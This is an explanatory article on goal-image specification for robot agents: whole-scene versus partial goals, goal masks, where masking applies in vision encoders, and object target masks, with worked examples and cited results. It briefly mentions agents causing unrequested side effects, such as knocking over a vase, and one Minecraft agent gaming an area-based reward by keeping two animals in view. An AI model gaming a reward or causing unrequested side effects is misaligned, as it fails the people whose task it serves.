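# Masked, object-centric and partial goals for agents that act toward a target image

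## What does a goal image ask for, and what does it mean to ask for only part of it?

A goal-conditioned agent is a real or simulated robot that takes a description of the desired outcome as input and chooses actions to achieve it. One common kind of description is a goal image, a picture of the scene as it should look when the task is done. Someone who wants a mug on the other side of the table can photograph the table with the mug there and give the robot the photo.

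But a photo records everything in front of the camera. It shows the requested change, which is the mug's new place. It also shows incidental differences, the ways the photo differs from the present scene that the person doesn't care about, such as the afternoon light, a nudged bowl, or the pose of the robot's arm. An agent that tries to match the whole picture tries to reproduce all of these. Several research groups have built agents that take only some parts of the target scene into account. Understanding what these designs change requires knowing how an agent uses the picture.

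### From a picture to an action

Many current systems plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a sequence of actions will change the scene. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses a typical version. An encoder, a neural network already trained on images, divides the current camera view into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and turns each of the 256 patches into a list of 1,280 numbers. It encodes the goal image in the same way. The world model uses the encoded view and a candidate sequence of actions to predict the encoding of the resulting scene. For each candidate, the planner computes the goal distance, which is the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in the predicted encoding and the goal encoding. It picks the candidate with the smallest goal distance.

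Planners usually search for good candidates with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences, scores each by its goal distance and keeps the best few. It then refits the sampling distribution to those few and repeats, so that later batches cluster around the better plans. Under model-predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action or a short block of actions from the best plan, then takes a new camera image and plans again. The new image lets the planner correct for errors in the last prediction.

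According to *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), this recipe has become a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller. Its weak point is that it depends heavily on one number. Hara and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Supervise What Decides Success* that the recipe ranks candidates only by their distance to the encoded goal, so what the person wanted can affect the plan only through that distance.

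The older alternative does not use search. Instead, a policy takes the current state and the goal and outputs the next action. The agent learns the policy by trial and error, using a reward that measures how well it is doing. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the training objective as the expected sum of rewards over many goals and starting states, with later rewards discounted. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), the agent receives a negative reward at every step on which it has not yet achieved the goal. Hindsight experience replay lets the agent learn from a run that missed its goal by treating the state where the run ended as the goal.

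The incidental differences still matter without the search. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) describes two usual rewards for goals given as target features of a state, including images. One grows steadily as the distance between the encoded state and the encoded goal shrinks, and the other is given only once that distance falls below a threshold. Both depend on the encoding, so if it captures the bowl, the bowl affects the policy during training rather than the plan at run time.

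### Goals as sets of states

The clearest way to define a goal is as the set of end states that count as success. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a goal this way, as a set of states that are desirable for the task. *Hindsight Experience Replay* uses an equivalent form, a test that every state either passes or fails.

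Suppose a scene has parts numbered 1 to n, with s₁ to sₙ for their present positions and g₁ to gₙ for their positions in the goal photo. Asking for an exact match would be hopeless, since two continuous quantities practically never coincide. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point and therefore counts a goal as reached when the distance falls below a small margin ε. The two kinds of goal are then:

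- A whole-scene goal is the set of states in which *every* part i lies within ε of gᵢ. This is one state up to a tolerance.
- A partial goal names a collection C of parts, and is the set of states in which every part in C lies within ε of its place in the photo. The parts outside C can be anywhere.

Any state that satisfies the whole-scene goal also satisfies the partial one, and usually many other states do too. In a two-dimensional example from *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the state is a point (x, y) and the goal fixes only x, so every point on a line satisfies it. Colas and colleagues treat image goals as the strictest constraints, each specifying a single target point, and class target block positions among the goals that specify a region.

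*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) lets an operator specify a partial goal directly. A goal in this paper is a reference state plus a "query", a list of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates of the reference count. By changing the query, the operator can use the same reference state to specify a goal for a cube's position, for its position and rotation, or for the robot's gripper without the cube.

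Benchmarks often use partial goals implicitly. A benchmark's success criterion, the test for whether a trial succeeded, can differ from the goal distance that the planner minimises. In the five tasks that Hara and Suzuki study, the criterion for moving a cube requires only that the cube come within 4 cm of its goal position. For stacking cubes, the object must come within 4 cm and the robot's hand within 2 cm. In either task, a trial succeeds if the condition holds at any step. The planner receives a goal image in both tasks and measures its distance to the whole encoding. When moving a cube, it therefore also tries to match the hand position in the image, which the success criterion doesn't include.

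Hara and Suzuki also found that the encodings are imprecise about the positions that determine success. On the stacking task, they could recover the hand's position from their baseline model's encoding only with a median error of 3.2 cm, well outside the tolerance. When they added a training term that rewarded the model for retaining both hand and object positions, success rose by about 5 percentage points from 30.1%. On the cube task, a similar term for the cube's position raised success by 3.4 points from 68.5%, while a term for the hand alone, which the success criterion for that task ignores, made no significant difference. These terms help the encoding keep the relevant positions but don't remove anything else, so the planner still compares everything in the encoding at test time.

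### Change it, leave it alone, or it does not matter

The set C divides things into those that count and those that don't, which is slightly too crude to describe what people want. A person can want an object changed, want it left alone, or not mind what happens to it.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, draw the distinction for an agent with a household task, such as turning off a switch in another room. The user wants the switch changed and considers all other features of the house either "free", meaning that the agent may change them (its own location, for instance), or "locked", meaning that it must never change them. If the agent doesn't know whether a feature is free or locked, such as a carpet that it might dirty on the way, it lists the feature as "unknown". To be safe, it treats every unknown feature as locked until the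 user says otherwise.

A protected entity is an object that the goal requires to stay unchanged. A side effect is a change the agent causes that nobody requested. Whether a side effect is harmless depends on the status of the thing changed.

A whole-scene image can express two of the three statuses. Objects that differ between the photo and the present scene should be changed, and objects that look the same should be left alone. The image cannot mark anything as "does not matter", because everything in view has some position and colour. A partial goal made by leaving things out gives that status to everything outside C, including objects the person would have protected if asked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point about objectives that concern one aspect of an environment, using the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving a box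 and knocks over a vase in its path. A partial goal can express all three statuses only if C also contains the protected entities, each with its present state as the target.

### The mug, the bowl, the arm and the vase

For example, a mug stands 40 cm from where a person wants it. The goal photo shows the mug in the right place, but it also shows a bowl 5 cm, and the robot's arm 30 cm, from where they are now. A vase is in the same place in the photo and the current scene. The person wants the mug moved and the vase left alone, and does not care about the bowl or the arm.

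In this example, the goal distance is the sum of the squared distances, in centimetres, between where each thing ends up and where the photo shows it. Plan A puts the mug exactly in place, touches no other object, and returns the arm to where it started. Plan B matches the bowl and the arm to the photo but leaves the mug 10 cm short.

| | Mug error | Bowl error | Arm error | Vase error | Whole-scene cost |
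|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present scene | 40 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 2,525 |
| Plan A | 0 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 925 |
| Plan B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Plan A does everything the person asked but has more than nine times the cost of plan B, which fails under any tolerance tighter than 10 cm. A planner that minimises this cost therefore picks plan B. Squaring the distances widens the gap, but plan B would win without it, since the plain sums are 35 and 10. Any plan that matches the bowl and the arm beats plan A if it leaves the mug within about 30.4 cm of its target (the square root of 925), which means carrying it less than 10 of the 40 cm.

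A plan that matched the whole goal image would reduce the goal distance to zero and deliver the mug. The problem arises when the robot cannot match everything, because its grip is imprecise or its planner looks only a few steps ahead. The arm then causes particular trouble because it is the only thing in the scene that the robot moves directly. Moving the arm to its position in the goal image immediately reduces the goal distance by 900. To fetch the mug afterwards, the robot must move the arm away again, which raises the distance before it can fall, and a planner with a short horizon may never choose to do that. A goal mask, a set of weights that determines which parts of the goal count toward the goal distance, removes the arm and the bowl from the sum.

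Real goal distances are not measured in centimetres. When the distance is an average over 256 patches, an object's weight depends on how much of the image it affects and how strongly the encoder responds to it, so a large arm can easily outweigh a small mug.

In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) call goal images "often over-specified" and report some evidence of the problem from a physical robot. They trained a robot arm to push blocks by imitating human demonstrations. One version took a photo of the finished scene as its goal, and the other took two clicked points and a label for the type of push. When the task was to push one of three blocks to a given place, the photo version succeeded in 40% of trials and the click version in 70%. They suspect that whoever staged the goal photo sometimes bumped neighbouring blocks, and that these accidental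 shifts interfered with the policy.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't fully explain the gap. Each figure rests on ten trials, and the photo version was behind even with a single block on the table and no neighbour to bump, at 60% against the click version's 85% over twenty trials. Pushing two blocks together fits the explanation better, because the gap widened from 10 points with only those two blocks on the table to 30 points with a third present. The click version was also given a label for the type of push, which the photo version had to infer.

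A whole-image distance can also mislead for reasons unrelated to incidental differences. In one of Mylonas and Spyropoulos's simulated tasks, a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach its goal, and positions just across the wall from the goal can look closer to it than they are. With the same encoder and world model, the planner succeeded in 54% of cases using the raw distance and 98% using one refitted from experience. A planner's failure with a goal image therefore doesn't by itself show that the image specified too much.

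### What the whole picture has in its favour

Many systems still compare whole pictures, mostly because doing so takes little setup. *Aim Short to Reach Far* says the recipe "needs nothing beyond a goal image". Nobody has to label objects, outline the mug or say which things matter, and a new task needs only a new picture. An image is also more precise than language, and *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes it as turning an ambiguous instruction into an explicit geometric target.

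A goal image can be generated or taken from a recording. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* generates it by editing the current camera view to fit an instruction. It reports that the robot succeeded less often with images from the editors that had the best general quality scores than with images from much smaller models tuned for the purpose. Evaluations often use recorded images instead. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) takes both the starting scene and the goal image from one demonstration, with the goal a fixed number of steps later, so some sequence of actions is guaranteed to reach it. This is a sensible way to test a planner, but it probably makes whole-scene goals look more effective than they are, because the lighting rarely changes between two nearby frames of one recording and nobody else is likely to have moved anything.

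The other advantage of the whole-scene distance is that it gives the vase some protection, even if the person never thought about it. The photo shows the vase in its present place, so the distance rises if the robot moves it. However, a plan can offset that increase by matching the photo more closely elsewhere. A plan that puts the mug, the bowl and the arm exactly where the photo shows them but shoves the vase 30 cm along the table has a distance of 900, which is slightly less than plan A's.

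## How does a goal mask limit what counts?

A goal mask multiplies each term of the goal distance by a weight. With mᵢ for the weight of part i, sᵢ for the place where it ends up and gᵢ for its place in the goal photo, the masked distance is

d = m₁(s₁ − g₁)² + m₂(s₂ − g₂)² + … + mₙ(sₙ − gₙ)²

A weight of 1 keeps a term, and a weight of 0 deletes it. Suppose the mug has weight 1 and everything else has weight 0. Plan A, which puts the mug in place but doesn't match the rest of the photo, now has a cost of 0. Plan B, which matches the bowl and arm but leaves the mug 10 cm short, still has a cost of 100, so the planner picks plan A.

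The same mask removes any protection the vase had. Plan C shoves the vase 30 cm along the table but matches the photo everywhere else.

| Parts with weight 1 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, bowl, arm and vase | 925 | 100 | 900 |
| Mug | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Mug and vase | 0 | 100 | 900 |

When the mask includes only the mug, plans A and C tie at 0, so the planner may choose either. Adding the vase to the mask breaks the tie.

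Weights between 0 and 1 are also possible. If the mug and vase keep weight 1 and the bowl and arm share a smaller weight w, plan A has a weighted error of 925w and plan B still has 100. Plan A has the lower error only if w is below about 0.108. The arm starts so far from its place in the photo that even dividing its weight by five would not be enough.

Here the person chooses the weights by hand, while some systems estimate them from examples. In one early use of goal masks, the training procedure chose them.

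### Masks that make practice easier

In *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018) used masks to give a learning robot easier goals to practise on. A simulated arm had to push a block to a point on a table or, in a harder task, lift it to a point in the air. The goal was the target's x, y and z coordinates. Masking z removes the hard part of the second task, because the block can reach the right x and y without leaving the table.

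Their method leaves the distance formula alone and edits the goal. At every step it replaces each masked element with the value the robot currently observes, oᵢ:

g′ᵢ = mᵢgᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)oᵢ

The difference between the observation and the edited goal is then mᵢ(oᵢ − gᵢ), which is zero for every masked element. With weights of 0 and 1, this gives exactly the masked distance. If height is masked and the target is 20 cm up, the edited goal height is 0 when the block is on the table and 5 cm when the block rises to 5 cm, so the robot always meets the height part of the goal.

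Eppe et al. also tried the more obvious method of setting masked elements to zero in both the goal and the observation, but it worked less well. They do not explain why. A likely reason is that zero is also a valid coordinate, so the policy cannot distinguish a masked height from a real height of zero.

The training procedure chose masks by difficulty, aiming for goals that the robot had a particular chance of reaching. This required a success rate for every mask, and the number of masks doubles with each added coordinate. Three coordinates give 8 masks, ten give 1,024 and thirty give over a billion. Eppe and colleagues avoided estimating each mask's rate separately by assuming that success on one coordinate is independent of success on the others. They estimated one success rate per coordinate and multiplied the rates of the unmasked coordinates to get the rate for a mask.

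That assumption looks doubtful for a robot that has to grasp a block before it can control any of the three coordinates in the air. In training, attempts with masks that kept the height succeeded much less often than estimated. The paper attributes this to the random actions added for exploration, which spoiled about 90% of those attempts. It also notes that the estimated and actual rates rose and fell together, which was enough for choosing practice goals.

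On the harder task, picking and placing a block, the median run never learned with hindsight experience replay but no masks. Adding masks made it converge after about 20 epochs, or rounds of training. On the pushing task, masks cut training from about 110 epochs to 70 without hindsight replay, but made results slightly worse with it. The best results came from practice goals with an estimated success chance between 10% and 40%.

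### Policies that accept any mask

A policy trained this way receives the edited goal but not the mask. When a goal element equals its current value, such as a block's height, the input is the same whether the person wants the block to stay at that height or doesn't care about its height. The policy therefore cannot distinguish a protected entity from one that does not matter.

*InterPrior* (Xu, Schulter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated human or humanoid robot that carries, pushes and lifts objects. Its goals are future states of the scene, with targets for the body parts, the object and the contacts between them. For each of these elements, the policy receives the difference between the target and present states, multiplied by the mask, and also the mask itself. The masked difference is zero both when an element is already at its target and when the goal sets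 no target for it. The policy can tell these cases apart because the mask is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

The simulated human has 52 body parts, which alone allow more than four quadrillion masks. Nobody could estimate a success rate for each, so training draws masks at random:

- The procedure decides separately for each body part and for the object whether the policy gets its target. If it hides a part, it hides everything about that part, including its position, orientation and velocity.
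- It reveals each human and contact target with probability 0.1 and the object's targets with probability 0.5. The policy therefore trains on about five body parts at a time, and on a goal for the object half the time.
- From one time step to the next, the mask stays the same with probability 0.99. Otherwise the procedure draws it again.

The last rule stops the targets from flickering. The controller acts 30 times a second, and with a fresh mask at every step, a hand's target would vanish and return many times before the hand could move far. Under the rule, a new mask is drawn about once every three seconds. When someone uses the finished controller, the mask stays fixed for the whole task, unless the task chains several goals.

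Training has three stages. First, an expert policy learns to imitate recorded motions, with the complete future motion as its input. A second policy then learns to reproduce the expert's actions from masked goals alone. In the third stage, this second policy practises by trial and error from unfamiliar starting positions and receives a fixed reward when the masked distance to a goal drops below a threshold. In this stage, the mask therefore applies to both the policy's input and its reward.

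For goals taken from a single future moment, the full system succeeded in 90.0% of trials, compared with 71.4% for MaskedMimic, an earlier masked policy, using the same improved expert. In the most revealing test, which has the sparsest goal, the simulated human starts anywhere within five metres of an object and must lift it by half a metre, with no target for any part of the body. The success rate was 41.1% before the trial-and-error stage and 88.6% after it. Random masks taught the policy to accept goals that concerned only the object, but the policy needed practice from new starting points to reach them reliably.

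Xu and colleagues also apply the mask when scoring, so these scores include errors on the revealed parts but not on the hidden ones.

InterPrior also changes its masks during execution. When a target joint is more than a metre away, the system keeps only the target for the body's overall position and masks the rest, so the figure walks over before reaching. If the goal requires both the body and the object to move but the figure isn't holding the object, the system masks every joint and sends the body to the object. This second rule addresses the same problem that the robot arm causes in the mug example.

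### Other things called masking

In robot navigation, "goal mask" has a rather different meaning. *NoMaD* (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trains one policy both to drive to a place shown in a goal image and to explore when it has no goal. The mask is a single switch that, when on, prevents the policy's later layers from using the encoded goal. During training, it is randomly on half the time.

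NoMaD also reverses the usual convention, since a mask of 1 hides the goal. In the terms used here, this sets every weight to 0. Every state then satisfies the goal, so the robot's behaviour depends entirely on the driving data it learned from. Exploring this way, the robot found its target in 98% of trials in unfamiliar places, compared with 90% when it had a goal image and a map of the place. The mask applies to the whole goal image, so it cannot select only part of it.

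Masking is also used to train world models. Researchers hide an object from the model and train it to predict that object from the others, so it has to learn how objects affect each other. If a hidden ball changes direction, for instance, the model can infer this only from what happened to the ball that hit it. This kind of masking changes what the model learns about the scene but does not limit what counts toward a goal.

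### Three places to mask an image

Eppe's robot and InterPrior both use state vectors, in which the mug would keep the same entry wherever it moved. In an image, each pixel corresponds to a fixed location in the frame. If someone outlines the mug in the goal photo, the same outline encloses bare table in the current view. A distance computed only within that outline hardly changes while the mug crosses the first 30 cm, then drops when the mug arrives. One remedy is to outline the mug separately in each image and use an encoder to turn each outlined image into a vector that reflects the mug's position.

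With either kind of outline, a designer can apply the mask at three points:

1. **To the pixels.** Black out everything outside the mask in both images, then encode them.
2. **To the patch features.** Encode the whole images, then set the features of all patches outside the mask to zero.
3. **To the final distance.** Leave the features alone, and give each patch's squared difference a weight when adding them up.

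Zeroing the masked patch features in both images gives the same result as weighting their distance terms by zero if the goal distance is a plain sum over patches, because two zeroed features differ by zero. The results differ when another network processes the features before the distance is computed. If the encoder averages all its patches into one vector, there are no separate patch terms to weight, so the mask has to be applied before the averaging.

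Masking the pixels is the cleanest of the three, but it fits badly with planners like Mylonas and Spyropoulos's, whose world model predicts encodings, not pixels. The mask would have to go on the camera image that enters the model, and would hide the arm when the model has to predict what the arm does to the mug. Masking the final distance instead lets the world model use the whole view, and the person can change the mask without encoding anything again.

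### Why masked features can still carry the arm

The two later masks can leave in information about what they remove, because a patch's features describe more than the patch. Many current encoders are vision transformers, which pass all the patches through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every patch with a weighted average of information from all the patches, a step called attention. The weights come from an exponential function, so none of them is exactly zero. After a dozen layers, the features at the mug's position can contain a good deal of information about the arm, which remains even if the arm's own patches are deleted.

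In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters where the mask is applied. They trained models to recognise 200 bird species from photographs, then tested them on the same species pasted onto different backgrounds. Some models had no mask, some had the background removed from the features, and some had it removed from the pixels. The table gives the percentage of birds each model identified correctly on the new backgrounds. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, an encoder that builds its features from small neighbourhoods of the image.

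| Encoder | No mask | Features masked | Pixels masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.55 | 76.55 | 86.93 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 68.36 | 74.76 | 88.81 |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 65.96 | 77.95 | 80.10 |
| ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 76.20 | 78.42 | 87.01 |

The frozen rows most closely match a planner that uses a ready-made encoder, because only the final classifier was trained on birds. In these rows, masking the vision transformer's features gained nothing, while masking its pixels gained over ten points. The convolutional network got most of the benefit from a feature mask, which is expected if its features stay near the part of the image they came from.

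Those masks came from a segmentation network, which can make mistakes. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with the true outlines in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. On the hardest group of images in a test that separates water birds from land birds, early masking scored 97.2% and feature masking 84.0%, so masking later did worse even with perfect outlines.

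The early mask works inside the encoder and leaves the pixels unchanged. Before each attention step, it adds minus infinity to the score of any pair of patches in which either one is masked. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the two patches exchange no information. The mask has to be strictly 0 or 1, because a soft mask that gives the background a small weight lets some background information through.

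A third study, *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026), measured the leak directly. It divided birds and faces into parts, averaged the features within each part, and trained simple classifiers to predict every part's attributes from the features of just one part, such as the colour of the wings from the features of the head. If features were local, a part's own features would predict its attributes far better than other parts' features would. With the encoder DINOv3, the advantage of using a part's own features on birds was only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1.

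Some of that is real correlation between parts, because a bird with a black head often has black wings. To account for this, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with attention blocked between parts, and the advantage rose to 0.070. On faces, where wearing a hat is a poor predictor of smiling, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. All seven encoders they could test both ways showed the same pattern.

None of the three papers computes a goal distance, so we can only infer how far this would mislead a planner. A classifier can pick out a faint trace that adds almost nothing to a squared difference. Suppose the feature at the mug's patch is a blend, with a share a from the arm's position and 1 − a from the mug's. Under a mask that keeps only this patch, plan A's squared distance from the goal is (30a)², because its arm is 30 cm from its position in the photo, and plan B's is (10(1 − a))². Plan B is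 closer to the goal only if a is above a quarter, which would be a very large leak.

A plan that matches the arm's position in the target image but leaves the mug just 1 cm short beats plan A once a exceeds 1/31, or about 3%. In this simple model, an agent using a masked distance would move the mug most of the way, then start to sacrifice the last centimetre to match the arm's position. Leakage should therefore do the most harm in tasks with tight tolerances.

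Blocking attention would prevent this, but the two-stage design in the 2026 paper, which finds the parts in one pass and encodes them separately in another, roughly doubles the computation. A planner would also need a world model that can predict the isolated features from the full view.

### Object masks as goals under a fixed camera

Two earlier systems avoided the leak by removing everything but the object before encoding. In both, the camera stayed still.

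*ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) is designed to keep the robot arm from affecting the reward. A standard program first learns the unchanging background from 2,000 images of the robot moving at random in an otherwise empty scene. Any pixels that differ from this background must belong to the robot, so they are used as labels to train a network that recognises it. When someone later adds an object, the system removes the background and the robot from the image, leaving only the object.

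ROLL masks the goal image and each new camera image. It then encodes both with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector from which it can roughly rebuild the image. The reward is minus the squared distance between the two vectors. Only the goal and the reward use masked images, while a second encoder gives the policy the whole current scene, since a robot that cannot locate its own arm will struggle to push anything.

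Skew-Fit, the whole-scene method that Wang and colleagues compared with ROLL, failed as expected from the mug example. On two tasks in which a simulated arm had to push a puck around a barrier, the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places. Skew-Fit's policy lined up the arm with the goal image but not the puck, while ROLL's policy lined up the puck. ROLL did much better on four of five tasks and about as well on the fifth, opening a door. When Wang and colleagues replaced ROLL's object encoder with the whole-scene one and kept the rest of the system, the policy for one of the barrier tasks learned nothing.

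Even after its pixels are removed, the arm can still block the camera's view of the puck, which leaves the masked image nearly empty and the reward meaningless. ROLL adds a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier frames, and trains it to give the same output whether or not part of the object is hidden. In a test that deleted 85% of the object's pixels, the system's estimate of the puck's position was off by about 1 cm on average, compared with 3.1 cm for the encoder alone.

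This mask is also less selective than a person might want, because it removes the robot and the fixed background but does not distinguish between loose objects. In the running example, it would give weight 1 to the mug, the bowl and the vase. Plan A would score 25, plan B 100 and plan C 900. The right plan, A, would win with the lowest score and the vase would still be protected, but the score would still slightly favor nudging the bowl.

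Cong, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning With Vision-Proprioception Model for Robot Planar Pushing*, dealt with blocked views by putting the camera underneath a transparent table, on which a robot arm pushed objects with a thin rod. To set a goal on the real robot, someone put the object where it should end up and took a picture from below. The objects were red, so a colour filter could turn each picture into a black-and-white silhouette, which kept lighting, texture and the arm out of the goal. An autoencoder compressed the current silhouette and the goal silhouette to six numbers each, and the policy received these along with the rod's position, which came from the robot's joints.

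The experiments also show that, even when a mask removes every incidental difference, the distance between encodings may not be the best guide to where the object is. Cong and colleagues trained policies with three rewards: one used the distance between the two encoded silhouettes, and two used the object's true position, which the simulator supplies. The best policy came from a true-position reward that depended only on whether the object was within 5 cm of its target. The autoencoder also blurred corners and rotation angles. This did not lower the measured success rate, because the success criterion ignored orientation, but it would matter to a person who wanted the mug's handle to point a certain way.

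A silhouette from a fixed camera can represent a place on the table because each pixel always shows the same spot. This is no longer true when the camera is mounted on the robot's arm. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead mark the object in the live view and update the mask at every step.

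## What if the mask marks the object in the agent's present view?

A target mask is a map over the agent's present camera view that marks the object to act on. An agent that uses one needs no picture of the finished scene, so it has no incidental differences to reproduce. But a target mask shows only where the mug is now, so the person also has to convey where it should go.

### How the agent receives the mark

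In Shahriar and colleagues' system, a robot arm carries a camera near its gripper. At every step, a detector finds the requested object in the camera image and draws a box around it. Pixels inside the box get the value 1 and all others get 0. The system adds this mask to the image as a fourth channel, next to red, green and blue, and stacks the three latest frames. The policy receives the stack along with the arm's joint positions and its own last action.

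This mask deletes nothing. The policy still sees the bowl and the vase, although the goal doesn't mention them.

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) explain why this should work well. The mask shows where the target is in the current camera image, so it changes as the arm moves. It also hides what kind of object the target is, so a mask on an unfamiliar object looks much like a mark on a familiar one. Recognising the object is left to the detector.

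### A reward from the size of the mark

The mask can also supply the reward, because the mug fills more of the image as the camera approaches it. Shahriar and colleagues first compute the fraction of pixels that the mask marks:

R′ = marked pixels ÷ all pixels

They then pass this fraction through a scaled sigmoid, an S-shaped curve stretched to run from 0 to 1:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The reward is 0 when nothing is marked and almost 1 when the mark fills the image. For small marks it is about five times the fraction. This helps because an object's area in an image shrinks roughly with the square of its distance, so a distant camera gets very little signal from the fraction alone. Suppose the box around the mug covers 1% of the image from 60 cm away:

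| Distance from camera to mug | Marked fraction R′ | Reward R |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 30 cm | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 20 cm | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 10 cm | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Moving from 60 to 30 cm adds 0.03 to the fraction of the image that the mask covers, but 0.15 to the reward. Once the mask covers about 29% of the image, the reward grows more slowly than the fraction.

All of this assumes the camera moves with the robot. With a camera fixed above the table, the mug's mask would stay the same size while the gripper approached, then shrink when the arm blocked the view, so the reward would fall just as the robot arrived. With a fixed camera, the mask still works as an input, but the reward would need a different formula.

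The mark's size replaces only the distance-to-target term of the reward. The agent also loses 1 point per step, which encourages it to finish quickly, and still gets a bonus for coming within a set distance of the object. Something other than the mask has to measure that distance. With this reward, two simulated arms learned to reach objects about as quickly as with the true distance, and training was more stable.

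Using a mask as both goal and reward predates the work of Shahriar and colleagues, who present it as new. Jiang and Lu had already combined a map of the target with a reward based on its area in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent plays the video game Minecraft. They found that if area alone is rewarded, an agent with two cows in view can collect a high reward by keeping both in the picture and approaching neither. To counter this, they give more weight to marked areas near the centre of the image. With two target animals present, the weighting raised success at hunting a cow from 14.5% to 67.0%, and at hunting a sheep from 59.8% to 82.3%.

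### Reaching known and new objects

The main experiment used simulated Franka Panda and UR10e robot arms and 20 everyday objects, such as a banana and a doughnut. Training used 15 of the objects and held out the other five. In each training episode, three to five objects lay on the table and the arm had 150 steps to reach one of them.

Shahriar and colleagues compared five ways of telling the agent which object to reach:

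- the target mask
- the object's exact 3D position, taken from the simulator
- a one-hot code, which is a list of 20 numbers with a single 1 in the object's place
- a text embedding, which is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a description of the object
- a close-up photo of the object.

They trained agents with eleven random seeds for each goal representation and gave them all the same distance-based reward, so the comparison tests the mask only as a way to specify the goal. Each agent then tried to reach every object 25 times, for 5,500 trials per representation. A trial succeeded if the gripper came within 10 cm of the object.

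The agents with masks succeeded in 99.9% of trials on both training and held-out objects. Those with 3D positions succeeded in 98.9% of trials on training objects and 98.8% on held-out objects. The other three kinds of agent learned poorly.

A flat mark in the image was enough to match exact 3D coordinates, which matters more than its one-point lead over them. But the simulator drew the masks from the true object positions, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when a robot has to find the object itself.

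The comparison with photos is also narrower than it may seem. The photo showed the object in close-up and contained no finished scene, so its failure says little about goal images. What it does show is how hard it is for a policy to learn to recognise an object and reach it at the same time. Wang and colleagues give figures for a similar simulated task, in which the arm had to touch the object with its gripper:

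| How the agent learns which object to grasp | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Target mask | 89% | 90% |
| Photo of the object | 62% | 28% |
| One-hot code | 13% | 20% |

A one-hot code can't generalise to new objects, because a new object's entry is always 0 during training. A photo could in principle work for new objects, but five examples were apparently too few for the policy to learn a general way of matching photos to objects.

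Masks did do worse than 3D positions in one respect. In a simulated arena, a wheeled robot had to drive to a coloured sticker on one of the walls. It learned faster with masks but ended up performing slightly better with positions, because they always indicated which way to turn. When the sticker was out of view, the mask was empty, and the robot had to rotate until the sticker appeared.

### Lifting objects, and moving to a real arm

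In a harder simulated task, the UR10e arm had to grasp one of six objects and lift it 30 cm. To grasp the object, the gripper had to be close to it and have its fingers lined up with it, so Shahriar and colleagues gave the mask-size reward only when the mark lay in the part of the image between the fingers. Once both fingers touched the object, the mask went blank, and rewards for contact and height replaced the mask-size reward.

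With the mask, nine of eleven seeds learned to lift the objects in over 90% of trials. Only two of eleven did so when the agent received 3D positions and a distance-based reward. In the failed runs, the agent hovered near the object without grasping it. Because the two versions differ in both goal input and reward, the agents with 3D positions might have done much better if they had also been rewarded for lining up their fingers.

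The team trained a reaching policy in simulation with perfect masks, then used it on a real UR10e arm without further training. On the real arm, the masks came from Grounding DINO, which detects objects from a text description. The same detector proved too error-prone when another arm had to learn from scratch. To prepare the policy for real camera images, the team blended each simulated image with a random photo from real robot tasks, in a ratio of 80 to 20, and they report that transfer depended on this step.

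The real arm reached familiar kinds of object in 96% of trials and each of two sets of new objects in 92%, a difference of one trial out of the 25 per set. The test was easier than in simulation, since the arm had to come within 15 cm rather than 10 cm. For one of the new sets, the average final distance was 13 cm, so many of those successes would probably have failed the simulation test.

### Which object, but not where it should go

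Writing the goal as a set of states shows what the mark leaves out. Let s be the place where the mug ends up, g its place in a goal photo and h the position of the gripper. A partial goal for the mug and a target mask on the mug then require different things:

- Partial goal: the distance between s and g is at most ε.
- Target mask: the distance between h and s is at most ε.

The second condition doesn't include the desired place g, so the gripper can satisfy it wherever the mug stands, even after knocking the mug further from where the person wanted it. Someone who wants the mug moved 40 cm can mark the mug, but the mark doesn't show where the mug should go, so the design suits reaching better than rearranging.

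In the lifting task, the reward fixes the target height at 30 cm for every object, and the mask only selects which object to lift. When Shahriar and colleagues had the real arm pick up and place objects, they wrote separate routines for grasping, lifting and placing.

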